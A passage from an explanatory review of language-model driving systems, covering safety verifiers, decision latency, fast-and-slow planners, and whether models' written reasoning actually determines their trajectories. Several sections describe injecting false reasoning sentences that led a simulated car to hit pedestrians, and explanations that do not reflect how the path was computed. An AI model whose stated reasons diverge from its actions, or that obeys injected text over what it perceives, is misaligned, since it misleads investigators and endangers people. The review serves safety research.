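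These results are still far better than DiLu's. On the same wider roads, DiLu's runs lasted 23, 16 and 10 seconds on average, compared with 29, 28 and 24 for LA-RL. The improvement can't all be attributed to the safety layer, because Shu and colleagues also trained LA-RL's small language model for the task. When they lowered the penalty for breaking the limit, the car drove up to 1 m/s faster and its success rates fell to 90, 87.5 and 77.5 percent. These percentages suggest 40 runs for each road, so the drop is one to three runs.

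In the design by Wang and colleagues, the limit remains a hard constraint, and the planner sends unsafe lane choices back to GPT-4. When no choice works, the car stays in its lane and brakes just enough to match the speed of the car ahead. In the lorry scene, that means braking at about (25² − 20²) / (2 × 40) = 2.8 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop.

Like SanDRA, this verifier assumes that every other car's true position lies within its predicted range. There is also no proof that a safe manoeuvre will always remain available. The fail-safe brake ignores the car behind because the ego vehicle usually drives faster than the simulated traffic, which would be a poor assumption on a real motorway. The full system completed all 17 simulated lane changes without a collision. Without the fail-safe brake, it crashed in 23 percent of runs. In a separate test of five runs, the full system averaged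 34.3 m/s without a collision, while the earlier agent was slower and crashed in four. With a planner that aims to travel as far as possible, a safeguard doesn't have to make the car slow.

Another approach replaces the proof with a learned prediction. In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), Sun, Sun and colleagues let a language model choose a type of action, such as a lane change. A trained network then predicts the next second for a gentle, a normal and a fast version of that action, and the system picks the version with the lowest penalty for coming close to others or leaving the lane. In 1,000 runs in CARLA, a detailed city simulator, the car covered 80 percent of its route on average, compared with 61 percent without the predictions. Hard braking fell from 207 to 25 events per route. Without the predictions, the controller had less information about risk and drove more cautiously.

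The number of runs with a collision fell from four to two, which is too small a change to be meaningful. Only 51 percent of runs reached their destination, even though the system had exact information from the simulator. The network's predicted position was off by 0.85 m on average after one second, so the check could miss a collision in a narrow gap. In *SARAD*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a small fine-tuned language model in a similar role. It predicts whether an action will lead to a collision and triggers simple rules, such as emergency braking, if it will. They report slightly longer runs and higher rewards than for a driver without the model, but they don't report a collision rate.

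A safeguard is weaker still if the language model can ignore it. *SafeDrive* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculates a risk score for each nearby vehicle and adds it to GPT-4's prompt as text. It reports a safety rate of 100 percent when GPT-4 has these scores and a memory of earlier scenes, compared with 69 to 77 percent for GPT-4 alone. But the test used recorded traffic, so the model's choices did not affect what happened next, and an action counted as safe if it would not have disrupted other vehicles. The scores improved the model's choices in these scenes, but nothing in the system would have stopped a dangerous action if the model had chosen one.

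## Can a language model decide fast enough?

The language model accounts for nearly all of SanDRA's decision time. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o running on a remote server and 0.67 seconds for a small Qwen3 model running on a local computer. (They give the Qwen3 model's size as 8 billion parameters in one place and 0.8 billion in another.) At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 139 m while GPT-4o decides and 17 m while Qwen3 does.

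Those figures no longer apply to models built for driving. In November 2026, NVIDIA reported that Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer made for cars. The ego vehicle travels 4 to 5 m in that time.

General-purpose models are still slow. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a car park, at no more than 3.5 m/s and with a safety driver ready to brake. The median wait before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the 127 m course, and it took just over five minutes.

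The table converts these times into distance. Its last column gives the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, calculated from the earlier formula with b = 6 m/s², c = 8 m/s² and the decision time as the reaction time.

| Model | Time per decision | Distance at 25 m/s | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in SanDRA | 5.56 s | 139 m | 152 m |
| GPT-6 Astra in the Corolla | 4.9 s | 123 m | 136 m |
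| Small Qwen3 in SanDRA | 0.67 s | 17 m | 30 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 0.16–0.19 s | 4–5 m | 17–18 m |

Delay therefore reduces efficiency as well as safety. If every car kept a 152 m gap, a lane would carry about 570 cars an hour, compared with 3,200 at the 0.4-second reaction time used earlier.

A car's reaction time can be almost twice its decision time. Suppose the car finishes each decision before starting the next, and a pedestrian steps out just after the cameras have taken the images for one decision. The pedestrian will first appear in the next set of images, and the car will react only when the decision based on those images is ready. At 190 milliseconds per decision, this takes up to 0.38 seconds, during which a car moving at 25 m/s travels 9.5 m.

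### Simulators that wait for the model

Many simulators pause while the model computes, which hides the delay. SanDRA made five decisions per simulated second, although GPT-4o needed more than five real seconds for each. On a road, GPT-4o's answers would have missed the 0.2-second deadline, and the car would have fallen back on its fail-safe plan. The previous section's results show how good the decisions were, but a car could not have made them in time.

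*DriveWLA* (2026) tests a model that needs about 1.7 seconds per decision, both with the simulator paused while the model computes and with it running. Letting the simulator run lowered the overall driving score from 41.5 to 29.4. The car completed less of its route and drove less smoothly, but its scores for avoiding collisions and for time to collision improved. Those two scores may have improved only because the car covered less ground and so met less traffic.

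In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately added delays to a driving system. The system predicts how the camera view will change and contains no language model, but a late command has the same effect whatever produced it. The researchers tested it three times on each of 220 simulated routes at each delay. The car completed 56 percent of its runs successfully with no delay, 52 percent with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 17 percent with 0.5 seconds and 1 percent with one second. A car designed for a one-second delay might do better, because the longer delays also meant fewer decisions and they did not retrain the system for them.

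Even a driving model can be this slow when it has too little computing power. *Patronus* (2026) describes a compressed Alpamayo 1.5 that shared one consumer graphics card with the simulator. The median computation took the equivalent of about 5 seconds of simulated driving, and each trajectory covered only 6.4 seconds.

### How Alpamayo 2 Edge became faster

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read essentially all the model's parameters from memory. The 34 billion parameters of Alpamayo 2 Super take up 68 GB at the usual two bytes each. According to *英伟达博客发声*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, the language part of Alpamayo 2 Edge has 2.45 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's installation process compresses each one to 8 bits, or one byte. That leaves about 2.5 GB to read, roughly 1/28 as much as for Super.

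A second technique, speculative decoding, produces several pieces per reading. A small draft model predicts the next few pieces. The main model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake.

When the model classifies a scene as routine, it outputs a single marker instead of a Chain of Causation, but still processes the images and computes a path. *TacitVLA* (2026) gives an idea of how much time this saves. On a data-centre chip, a driving model that wrote its reasoning first took 269 milliseconds to produce an action, while one that didn't took 127. A car at 25 m/s travels about 3.6 m in the extra 142 milliseconds.

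Finally, the separate action expert, with about 0.2 billion parameters, produces the whole path in only ten passes. Writing the path's 128 numbers as text would take at least 128 passes through the much larger language part. Other developers speed up the writing. *BLUE* (2026) mentions a method that fills in several parts of a fixed explanation template at once.

### What a smaller model may lose

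NVIDIA says a key challenge in making the model small enough for a car is preserving the quality of its reasoning and driving. It trained Alpamayo 2 Edge on explanations generated by the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, so Edge may have inherited Super's mistakes. NVIDIA then trained Edge further in a closed-loop simulator, which improved its closed-loop performance by 48.9 percent over the best version without such training.

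Leiphone reports that after that training, the model drove an average of 15.15 km between events in which it left the road or caused a crash. At 25 m/s, that distance takes about ten minutes. The test covered 875 simulated scenes, each driven three times. If the scenes were harder than ordinary traffic, the model would drive farther between such events on an average road, but the distance would have to be vastly longer for the model to be considered safe on its own.

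Neither number measures what was lost in shrinking the model. To measure that, testers would have to run the small and large models in the same scenes, including many rare ones, where the small model's narrower knowledge probably matters most.

Automatic scores for the explanations can also be misleading. In an experiment with Alpamayo 2 Super, training with a baseline reward raised the automatic score by 13.4 percent but human ratings by only 1.8 percent. With a reward from AlpaJudge, a scoring model that NVIDIA calibrated against human judgement, the automatic score rose by 10.2 percent and human ratings by 11.4 percent.

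### Who decides that a scene needs reasoning?

In Alpamayo 2 Edge, the driving model itself decides whether to reason about a scene, and NVIDIA has not disclosed any separate risk detector. If the model overlooks a hazard, it treats the scene as routine and skips the reasoning that might have revealed the hazard.

In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a separate small network to decide whether a scene needs reasoning or can take a fast path. The network examines the image features before the language model writes anything. They treat sending a complex scene down the fast path as a safety error and penalise it in training. Their labels count any scene with a traffic light, darkness or bad weather as complex. This caution limits the time saved, and average delay was only 17 percent lower than with reasoning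 in every scene. The system also did worse in poor visibility and in scenes that depended on traffic signs.

Complexity may be the wrong criterion for deciding how long a model should reason. There is time to reason at a complicated junction when the car is stopped, but none when a child runs into the road, even though that scene is simple. *CAR-VLA* (2026) therefore reserves long reasoning for complex scenes with low risk, and uses a brief text about the threat whenever risk is high.

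A more basic problem is that reasoning often doesn't help. *SAGE-Drive* (Rong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared planning with and without reasoning on the same 1,497 scenes in an open-loop test. Reasoning brought the planned path closer to the human driver's in 53.5 percent of scenes and moved it further away in 46.5 percent, and the average benefit was close to zero.

Rong and colleagues then trained a program to predict the benefit of reasoning in each scene, and used reasoning only where the predicted benefit was highest. With reasoning in 35 percent of scenes, the average error was 1.5148 m, practically the same as the 1.5141 m with reasoning in every scene. But when the program chose 20 percent of scenes, the average error was only 6 mm lower than with a random choice. The program also ranked all the test scenes before choosing, which a car can't do with scenes it hasn't encountered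 yet.

### A fast planner with a slow adviser

A car can run a fast system and a slow one at the same time instead of choosing between them for each scene. A small planner drives continuously, while a larger language model processes the scene at a slower rate and passes its output to the planner.

In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a system with a slow part and a fast part for the CARLA simulator. The slow part is a language model with 7 billion parameters that takes in the navigation instruction and the camera history. It writes no explanation, but every 0.2 seconds it adds the latest view to a store of internal values that summarises the scene. The fast part has 337 million parameters and runs at every simulator step of 0.05 seconds. It reads the stored summary and the current image, then outputs five points for the car to follow.

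During training, the researchers randomly withheld the newest part of the summary, so the fast part learned to correct old context with the current image. The fast part's computation took 32 milliseconds. The complete step, including sensor data handling, took 58 milliseconds, slightly longer than the simulator step, so the simulator still had to wait.

The comparison system ran the same language model at every second step and repeated its previous command in between. On 32 short routes, the new system completed 94 percent of the distance, up from 37 percent, but it hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the older one. To separate the causes, Li and colleagues also ran the new system's fast part at the old pace. They found that quicker reactions kept the car moving but did not help it deal with the traffic it then met. Running the fast part at every step, rather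 than every second step, raised completion from 82 to 94 percent and cut red-light violations by a third, but worsened the overall score for avoiding infractions.

On long routes in another town, the older system completed 13 percent of the distance but earned the higher driving score, largely because it stood still. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of readiness for the road.

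### Which reaction time counts

If a pedestrian steps out in front of this car, the fast part could respond within about 0.12 seconds, allowing for one missed image, whatever the language model is doing. At 25 m/s, the car travels 3 m in that time. The gap is wider in the SWIFT system, where the fast part decides in 0.11 seconds but the background picture of the scene is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old, long enough for the car to travel 25 to 48 m at motorway speed. When Wang and colleagues blocked the current images from the fast part, success in emergency-braking scenes fell from 88 to 62 percent.

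A fast-and-slow design reacts quickly only to hazards that its fast part can recognise. A small planner may not distinguish a truck about to lose its cargo, the example that motivated DiLu, from any other truck. If only the language model detects the danger, the car reacts at the language model's speed, so the design is slower for the unfamiliar hazards that developers most needed a language model to handle.

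The advice can also be wrong by the time it arrives. In the lorry scene, the car in the left lane is 30 m behind and closing at 6 m/s. If the language model takes 5.56 seconds to advise the ego vehicle to pull out ahead of that car, the car will have closed 33 m and be alongside. Advice to wait would go out of date moments later, once the car has passed.

An instruction such as "go now" goes out of date faster than a description of the road. Wang and colleagues trained their slow part to anticipate the next 2 seconds. It starts an update every second and takes 0.94 seconds to finish, so the information it gives the fast part is never more than 1.94 seconds old. In an open-loop test, using background information up to 1.5 seconds old had almost no effect on the results as long as the fast part also had current images. *AutoMoT* (2026) likewise reports only a minor effect from context that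 was one second old.

Explicit advice needs an expiry time and a check against the current scene before the car acts on it. *ASSCG* (Ang et al., 2026) goes further by training a program to decide when to query the slow model for new advice, when to reuse the old advice and when to drop it.

### The slowest answer and the lost connection

The average computing time gives little information about decisions that arrive too late. Lin and colleagues left outliers and runs of more than 30 seconds out of their chart of computing times, so some runs evidently took that long. A car moving at 25 m/s travels 750 m in 30 seconds. A car that decides five times a second makes 18,000 decisions an hour, so even if only one in 10,000 is late, it makes a late decision almost twice an hour.

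Written reasoning adds delay, and longer texts add more. Skipping the text in routine scenes lowers the average delay, but the slowest decisions still include the full explanation and tend to come in difficult scenes. Engineers can cap the length of the text or let the fast part act without waiting for it. They also have to measure the slowest cases over very long runs. The longest of eight updates by SWIFT's slow part took 0.945 seconds, leaving 55 milliseconds before the next was due, but eight measurements are too few to show how often it would overrun.

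The safe gap then has to be based on a deadline for the model's decision, with a fixed response if the model misses it. SanDRA also uses its fail-safe plan if the connection to the remote model drops. The Corolla reached its models through a phone hotspot, and each command expired after a set time, at which point the car braked. This kept the car from driving on without instructions, but under Claude Fable 5.1 it stood still for long periods while waiting for the model's next command.

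A car that depends on a remote language model for every decision would have to stop wherever the signal fails, and an outage at the provider could stop a whole fleet at once. Stopping is acceptable in an empty car park but not in motorway traffic, so a remote model is suitable only as an adviser to a car that can keep driving safely without it.

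## Does the stated reasoning determine what the car does?

Written reasoning slows a driving model, and developers accept the delay partly because the text is supposed to explain the driving. An investigator who reads after a crash that the car braked for a pedestrian learns why it braked only if that reasoning helped cause the braking. If the car would have followed the same trajectory whatever the model had written, the investigator has only a plausible story, and an engineer can't change how the model drives by correcting its reasoning.

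Researchers test this by changing the reasoning text and measuring how the trajectory changes. Rewriting the reasoning of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 changes its trajectory, but the camera images have a much larger effect. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the trajectory depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text means.

### Two routes from the cameras to the path

Alpamayo's action expert, which produces the trajectory, can use both the images and the model's text. When the car stops at a red light, the action expert may have braked because the model wrote that the light was red, or it may have responded directly to the images. The text and the trajectory agree in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't show which one occurred. Tang and colleagues warn of the second case, in which the text looks like reasoning but a separate part of the model produced the action.

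*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Under the paper's strictest definition of faithfulness, the images determine the text and the text alone determines the path. If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the images showed.

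A model that met that definition could not drive well with one-sentence explanations, because "change lane left" doesn't specify where the left lane is or how it bends. The model must also use the images directly to plan its path. A practical test is to change only the text and measure how far the path moves and in which direction.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four models: Alpamayo 1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes a longer chain of reasoning and then continues with the path as a series of coded movements. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, and a planner turns its internal summary of those questions and answers into a path.

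Each model first wrote its reasoning for a recorded scene and produced a path. The researchers then edited the reasoning and had the model recompute the path from the same images, past motion and random seed. In one edit, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". Other edits negated the decision with a fixed template, inserted a decision from another scene, deleted the text, or replaced it with meaningless punctuation.

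Any new wording can disturb a neural network a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also tried a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If an edit moved the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase by 0.3 m, the effect of the changed meaning would be 0.6 m. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres. They tested ORION on a different set of recordings from the other three.

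| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |

For Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest edit to its stated reasoning moved the path 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, but this is a demanding comparison, because blanking the cameras removes everything the model can see of the road, while the edit changes one sentence. The edit still moved the end of the path by 2.1 m on average, which could take a car out of its lane if the shift were sideways. The measure doesn't separate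 sideways shifts from changes in speed or show whether the path moved in the direction that fits the new text.

Alpamayo 1.5's text can change its driving but isn't necessary for it. Deleting the text altogether changed the model's path no more than rewording it did, probably because a true explanation mostly repeats what the action expert can already get from the images. A false explanation pulls the path away from the one it would have produced from the images alone.

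AutoVLA and ORION show the opposite pattern. On average across the two models, deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler moved the path 16 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Changing the text's meaning moved the path only 3 percent as far. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second set of recordings, so the choice of scenes probably isn't the cause.

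### Does the car go to the side it names?

Manalu and colleagues also examined unedited outputs that included a stated move to the left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46 percent) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49 percent), about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93 percent), and in 66 of 74 (89 percent) on the recordings used for the Alpamayo models.

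The Alpamayo figures may be misleading, because the researchers used the raw endpoint of the path to judge whether the car went left or right. On a road that bends right, a car that stays in its lane ends up to the right of where it was first pointing. After s metres on a bend of radius R, the sideways offset is roughly s²/(2R). A car at 15 m/s covers 96 m in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory, so on a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m it ends about 9.2 m to the right. If it also moved one 3.5 m lane to the left, as its text said, it would still end 5.7 m to the right, and the test would count this as a contradiction.

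This is an inference from the method, and the number of scenes affected is unknown. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) supports the general point. It notes that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, and its automatic checks found mismatches more reliably when they used positions relative to the lane. Its human labellers also found better agreement for Alpamayo 1.5, with 74 of 100 paths matching explanations they had judged reliable, though that count includes decisions about speed.

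Bends in the road would also distort the comparison between models, because they can easily obscure a one-metre nudge around a parked lorry but not a turn at a junction. On the first set of recordings, the typical endpoints of AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths were 7 m apart, which suggests many real turns, while those of Alpamayo 1.5 were 1 cm apart. Repeating the count with positions measured from the lane would show how much of the difference between the models is due to bends.

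AutoVLA's high score doesn't show that its text affects the car's path, either. The model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" in the text and a left turn in the path, even if the text had no effect on the path. The editing test avoids both problems because it compares two paths in the same scene, with the same instruction and the same bend.

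### Removing the object from the picture

Manalu and colleagues then changed the images instead of the text. They erased the object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame, along with its shadows and reflections. The model then wrote new reasoning and produced a new path. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

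The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object. This is good evidence that the models describe what is in front of the cameras, at least for the object they identify as most important. The planned path didn't always change with the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its reasoning changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no count, so the mismatches could be common or rare.

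### Injected sentences in a simulator

*VLADriveBench*, a set of tests by researchers at Uber, reaches a stronger conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They placed the car on an empty road in the CARLA simulator and replaced its reasoning at every step with a sentence such as "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane," although there was no stationary car. They first checked the method by feeding the model's own text back in, and the path stayed exactly the same.

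At a single step, the false sentence about a stationary vehicle shortened the distance that the model planned to cover in the next 2 seconds by 0.39 m. The false sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. These shifts are small, but each matches the meaning of its sentence. When the car drove on the altered plans, the effects of the braking sentences built up, because each new plan started from a lower speed. After 5.9 seconds, the sentence about a stationary vehicle had left the car 20 m behind where it would otherwise have been. The instruction to accelerate made no measurable difference over the same drive.

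The stated reasoning did affect the driving on another road, where Alpamayo 1.5 kept reporting speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four runs. When its reasoning was replaced with the sentence about accelerating, it finished every run. In this small example, the model's own false statements biased the car toward conservative driving.

The same influence can be dangerous. The researchers put an obstacle on the simulated road and told the model throughout that the road was clear. The car had always stopped when the model used its own reasoning, but with the false sentence it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the ego vehicle stopped as usual despite the sentence. Text seems to override the visual input only when the obstacle is less visually prominent, as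 pedestrians are compared with cars.

ORION's speed changed with its text in ways unrelated to the text's meaning. It drove at 8.2 m/s instead of 6.5 when told that a pedestrian was blocking the lane. One passage of its own text slowed it down, but the same words in random order slowed it just as much, and the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, slowed it about twice as much.

Yet ORION looked more faithful when the researchers only compared each model's stated intention with its change of speed. The two matched in 74 to 100 percent of each stretch of road for ORION. For Alpamayo 1.5, they matched in as little as 13 percent when it approached a stopped car, mainly because it had already slowed to a crawl while its stated intention was still to slow down. A manufacturer that judged explanations by this agreement alone would therefore have preferred the less faithful model.

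The simulator probably exaggerates Alpamayo's dependence on text. The model learned from real camera images, and CARLA's artificial ones are unfamiliar to it, so the images may guide the path less than they would on a real road. The Uber researchers treat the effects they measured as an upper limit. ORION was trained on data from CARLA, so it doesn't have this problem with unfamiliar images.

### Why another test found no influence

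Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, came to the opposite conclusion about the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. They took a recorded scene in which the ego vehicle accelerates through a green light and gave the model five false rationales. One said a pedestrian was approaching, and another said the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. The others called for accelerating, turning left and turning right. The five paths should have diverged if the text mattered, but they stayed close together, and Chembu and colleagues describe the reasoning as ornamental.

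| | Manalu and colleagues | *VLADriveBench* | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the text | Edits to the model's own reasoning | New sentences, repeated at every step | Five new rationales |
| Measure | Average shift of the path, compared with a paraphrase | Change in distance travelled | Visible spread of the paths in a plot |
| Setting | 349 recorded events, open-loop | Empty simulated roads, open-loop and closed-loop | One recorded scene, open-loop |
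| Result for Alpamayo 1.5 | Moderate effect | Strong effect | No effect |

The disagreement comes partly from how the effect is measured. A change of 0.39 m over 2 seconds is hard to see in a plot of a path many metres long, but easy to detect when averaged over hundreds of steps. The closed-loop test makes the change larger. The images should also dominate in a scene with a clearly visible green light, and one scene can't represent the several hundred that Manalu and colleagues used.

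One result is hard to explain if images normally outweigh the text. Chembu and colleagues also hid the images and the car's past motion, so the false rationale was the model's only description of the scene and should have had more influence. Alpamayo 1.5's paths still didn't vary with the rationale, although another driving model, OpenREAD, began to follow the rationales once the images were gone. The injected text may never have reached Alpamayo's action expert. VLADriveBench ruled out this kind of fault by feeding the model's own text back in, but Chembu and colleagues don't describe a similar control. The evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's text has some influence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has none.

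Most of CausalDriveBench tests whether models understand causes, not whether their stated reasoning determines what the car does. One part describes a change to the scene in words and asks for a new path. Alpamayo 1.5's path moved clearly in the required direction in 17 percent of 1,000 cases and stayed essentially the same in 34 percent. However, the images still showed the unchanged scene, so relying on them over the description wasn't necessarily a mistake.

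They also found almost no correlation between how well 13 models answered questions about causes and how accurately they planned. This comparison between models can't show whether any one model's text influences the path it plans.

### Which Alpamayo-R1 did they test?

In VLADriveBench, the injected sentences affected Alpamayo 1.5 between 1.6 and 8 times as much as Alpamayo-R1. The paper's text gives the difference as three to five times, but its tables don't support that. Manalu and colleagues also found Alpamayo-R1, the older model, less sensitive to meaning. Both teams link the difference to the reinforcement-learning stage of Alpamayo 1.5's training.

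The sources disagree about whether Alpamayo-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues write that it had only supervised training, in which a model copies examples, and VLADriveBench also says it had no reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's paper, write that it was trained with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning and actions agree. Both accounts could be right if NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on the model in its paper but not on the version it released for download. The two teams that edited the model's reasoning used the released version, so their results shouldn't be read as a test of the model in the paper.

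These results also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in this last training stage, but according to VLADriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. Any of these three differences could have made its path more responsive to text.

### Training without the reasoning

Older evidence comes from models trained with some of the information missing. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning and trained several versions of the same model on it. Some versions learned without the reasoning, some without the images, and some without what they call priors, which are text descriptions of the car's current state, recent motion and navigation goal.

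Planning scores fell sharply without the priors but barely changed without the reasoning. A version without images or reasoning planned at least as well as the full model. Song and colleagues therefore proposed the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, in which the reasoning is a by-product of training and the path comes mostly from the priors. A car's recent motion predicts its next few seconds well, so a model can score well by continuing that motion.

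The hypothesis fits AutoVLA and ORION better than it fits Alpamayo 1.5. As Manalu and colleagues point out, the experiment compares different models and never changes the reasoning of a trained model. A model trained without reasoning may learn another way to plan equally well, so equal performance doesn't prove that a model trained with reasoning ignores it.

The training data may also have encouraged the split between the reasoning and the path. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning after showing it the path the human driver went on to take, so the examples were explanations after the fact. NVIDIA's labellers, by contrast, could cite only causes visible up to the moment of decision. Reinforcement learning didn't repair the link in Song and colleagues' models, but the rewards covered only position, speed and the format of the answer, not whether the path matched the reasoning.

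In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report that reasoning reduced the error of an already trained model, Alpamayo-R1. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, with clean images and with added noise, fog, darkness or glare. Its average error was 2.06 m when it could write its explanation and 2.33 m when they cut the explanation off after one token (a word or part of a word). The gain was small in any one scene but appeared under every condition, and it was largest for lane changes.

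They acknowledge that this changes the amount of text as well as the reasoning. The amount may matter. When Manalu and colleagues deleted Alpamayo-R1's text, its path moved 0.22 m more than when they paraphrased the text, but when they filled the space with punctuation, the path moved only 0.03 m more than with the paraphrase. The model may plan worse when the text it always had in training is missing. Scoring the paths produced with filler against the human driver's would test this directly.

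The better-known result in the same paper is a correlation. When bad images changed the explanation, the path deviated by 21.8 m on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 m deviation when the explanation stayed the same. As the formula is written, these figures combine the errors at all 64 points of the path, so the typical shift per point is about an eighth as large, or 2.7 m and 0.5 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that the link need not be causal. For example, fog can make the model overlook the car ahead, which can spoil both the explanation and the path. A changed explanation might still be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't influence the path.

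### Better paths without better reasons

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without a matching improvement in its explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model before and after this training on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's plan was closer to what the human driver did.

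The trained model often planned better even where its explanation was unchanged or worse. Its sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its explanation had also improved, which suggests some connection, but that accuracy also improved in scenes where neither explanation fitted what was on the road. The 200 scenes were split into groups too small to measure the connection precisely, and Foutter and colleagues call it inconclusive. The results do show that a more accurate path isn't enough to establish that the reasoning is better.

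### Rewarding agreement between words and path

The obvious remedy is to reward agreement between the reasoning and the action. NVIDIA's reward for Alpamayo has separate parts for the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action and the quality of the trajectory. According to Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA added the consistency part after finding that rewarding good reasoning alone made the trajectories less accurate. Yu and colleagues mention that WorkDrive, another driving system, similarly rewards a trajectory for matching the stated sideways manoeuvre.

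A model can earn such a reward by learning to follow its stated reasoning, or by learning to predict the path it would have taken anyway and describe that path. The second method produces accurate descriptions, which are useful to a passenger, but correcting the text would not correct the driving. To reward the first method, developers could change the text during training and score whether the path changes to match.

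Foutter and colleagues extend the reward to the whole chain of reasoning. They divide it into a description of the scene, a justification and a high-level action. A trained critic called Pinocchio then checks five links:

- The description fits the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The action follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the action.
- The path also fits the justification.

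Under their formal definition, a chain is inconsistent if any link breaks. If each link held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a five-link chain would hold only 77 percent of the time.

Using Pinocchio's scores as a reward raised faithfulness by 4 percent over training that rewarded only agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18 percent over training that rewarded only accurate paths. Driving performance stayed competitive. On artificially altered images of rare situations, the model responded to the change 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. However, Foutter and colleagues show that passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since the model can still give a consistent explanation for a path it computed in another way.

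Rewarding consistency may also make a model worse at answering questions. On CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 37 percent, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent, scored 71 percent. They suspect that the consistency reward ties the reasoning to ordinary driving and penalises correct reasoning about unusual cases. OpenREAD, whose reward scores answers separately from paths, scored only 2 points below its own parent model.

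The explanation is plausible but untested. It is based on three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained one of them with a different reward. Random guessing would have scored 46 percent, so part of Alpamayo's low score may come from a tendency to give one kind of answer, or from answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

Developers can also make the stated reasoning easier for the driving model to follow. *XCoT-VLA* (XPeng Foundation Model Team, 2026) replaces free text with two to six labels from a fixed list, such as "decelerate" or "hold for a red light". In training, the part of the model that produces the path receives the correct labels for each recorded drive, which encourages it to use them. In lane changes, the sideways error at the end of the path fell from 1.62 m to 0.65 m. However, that part of the model can still use the images directly, and greater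 accuracy doesn't show that the path would follow a different label. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels, as others have done with sentences.

A model that closely follows its stated reasoning also acts on the mistakes in it, as happened with the simulated pedestrians. VLADriveBench suggests catching false statements before they reach the path planner, or limiting how far text can influence decisions that affect safety. Such a limit could let text make the car slow down for a hazard that the images barely show, but never let it cancel braking that the images call for. This would have protected the pedestrians, but the car that reported nonexistent speed bumps and animals would have stayed stuck.

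## Can the stated reasoning be used to catch errors on the road?

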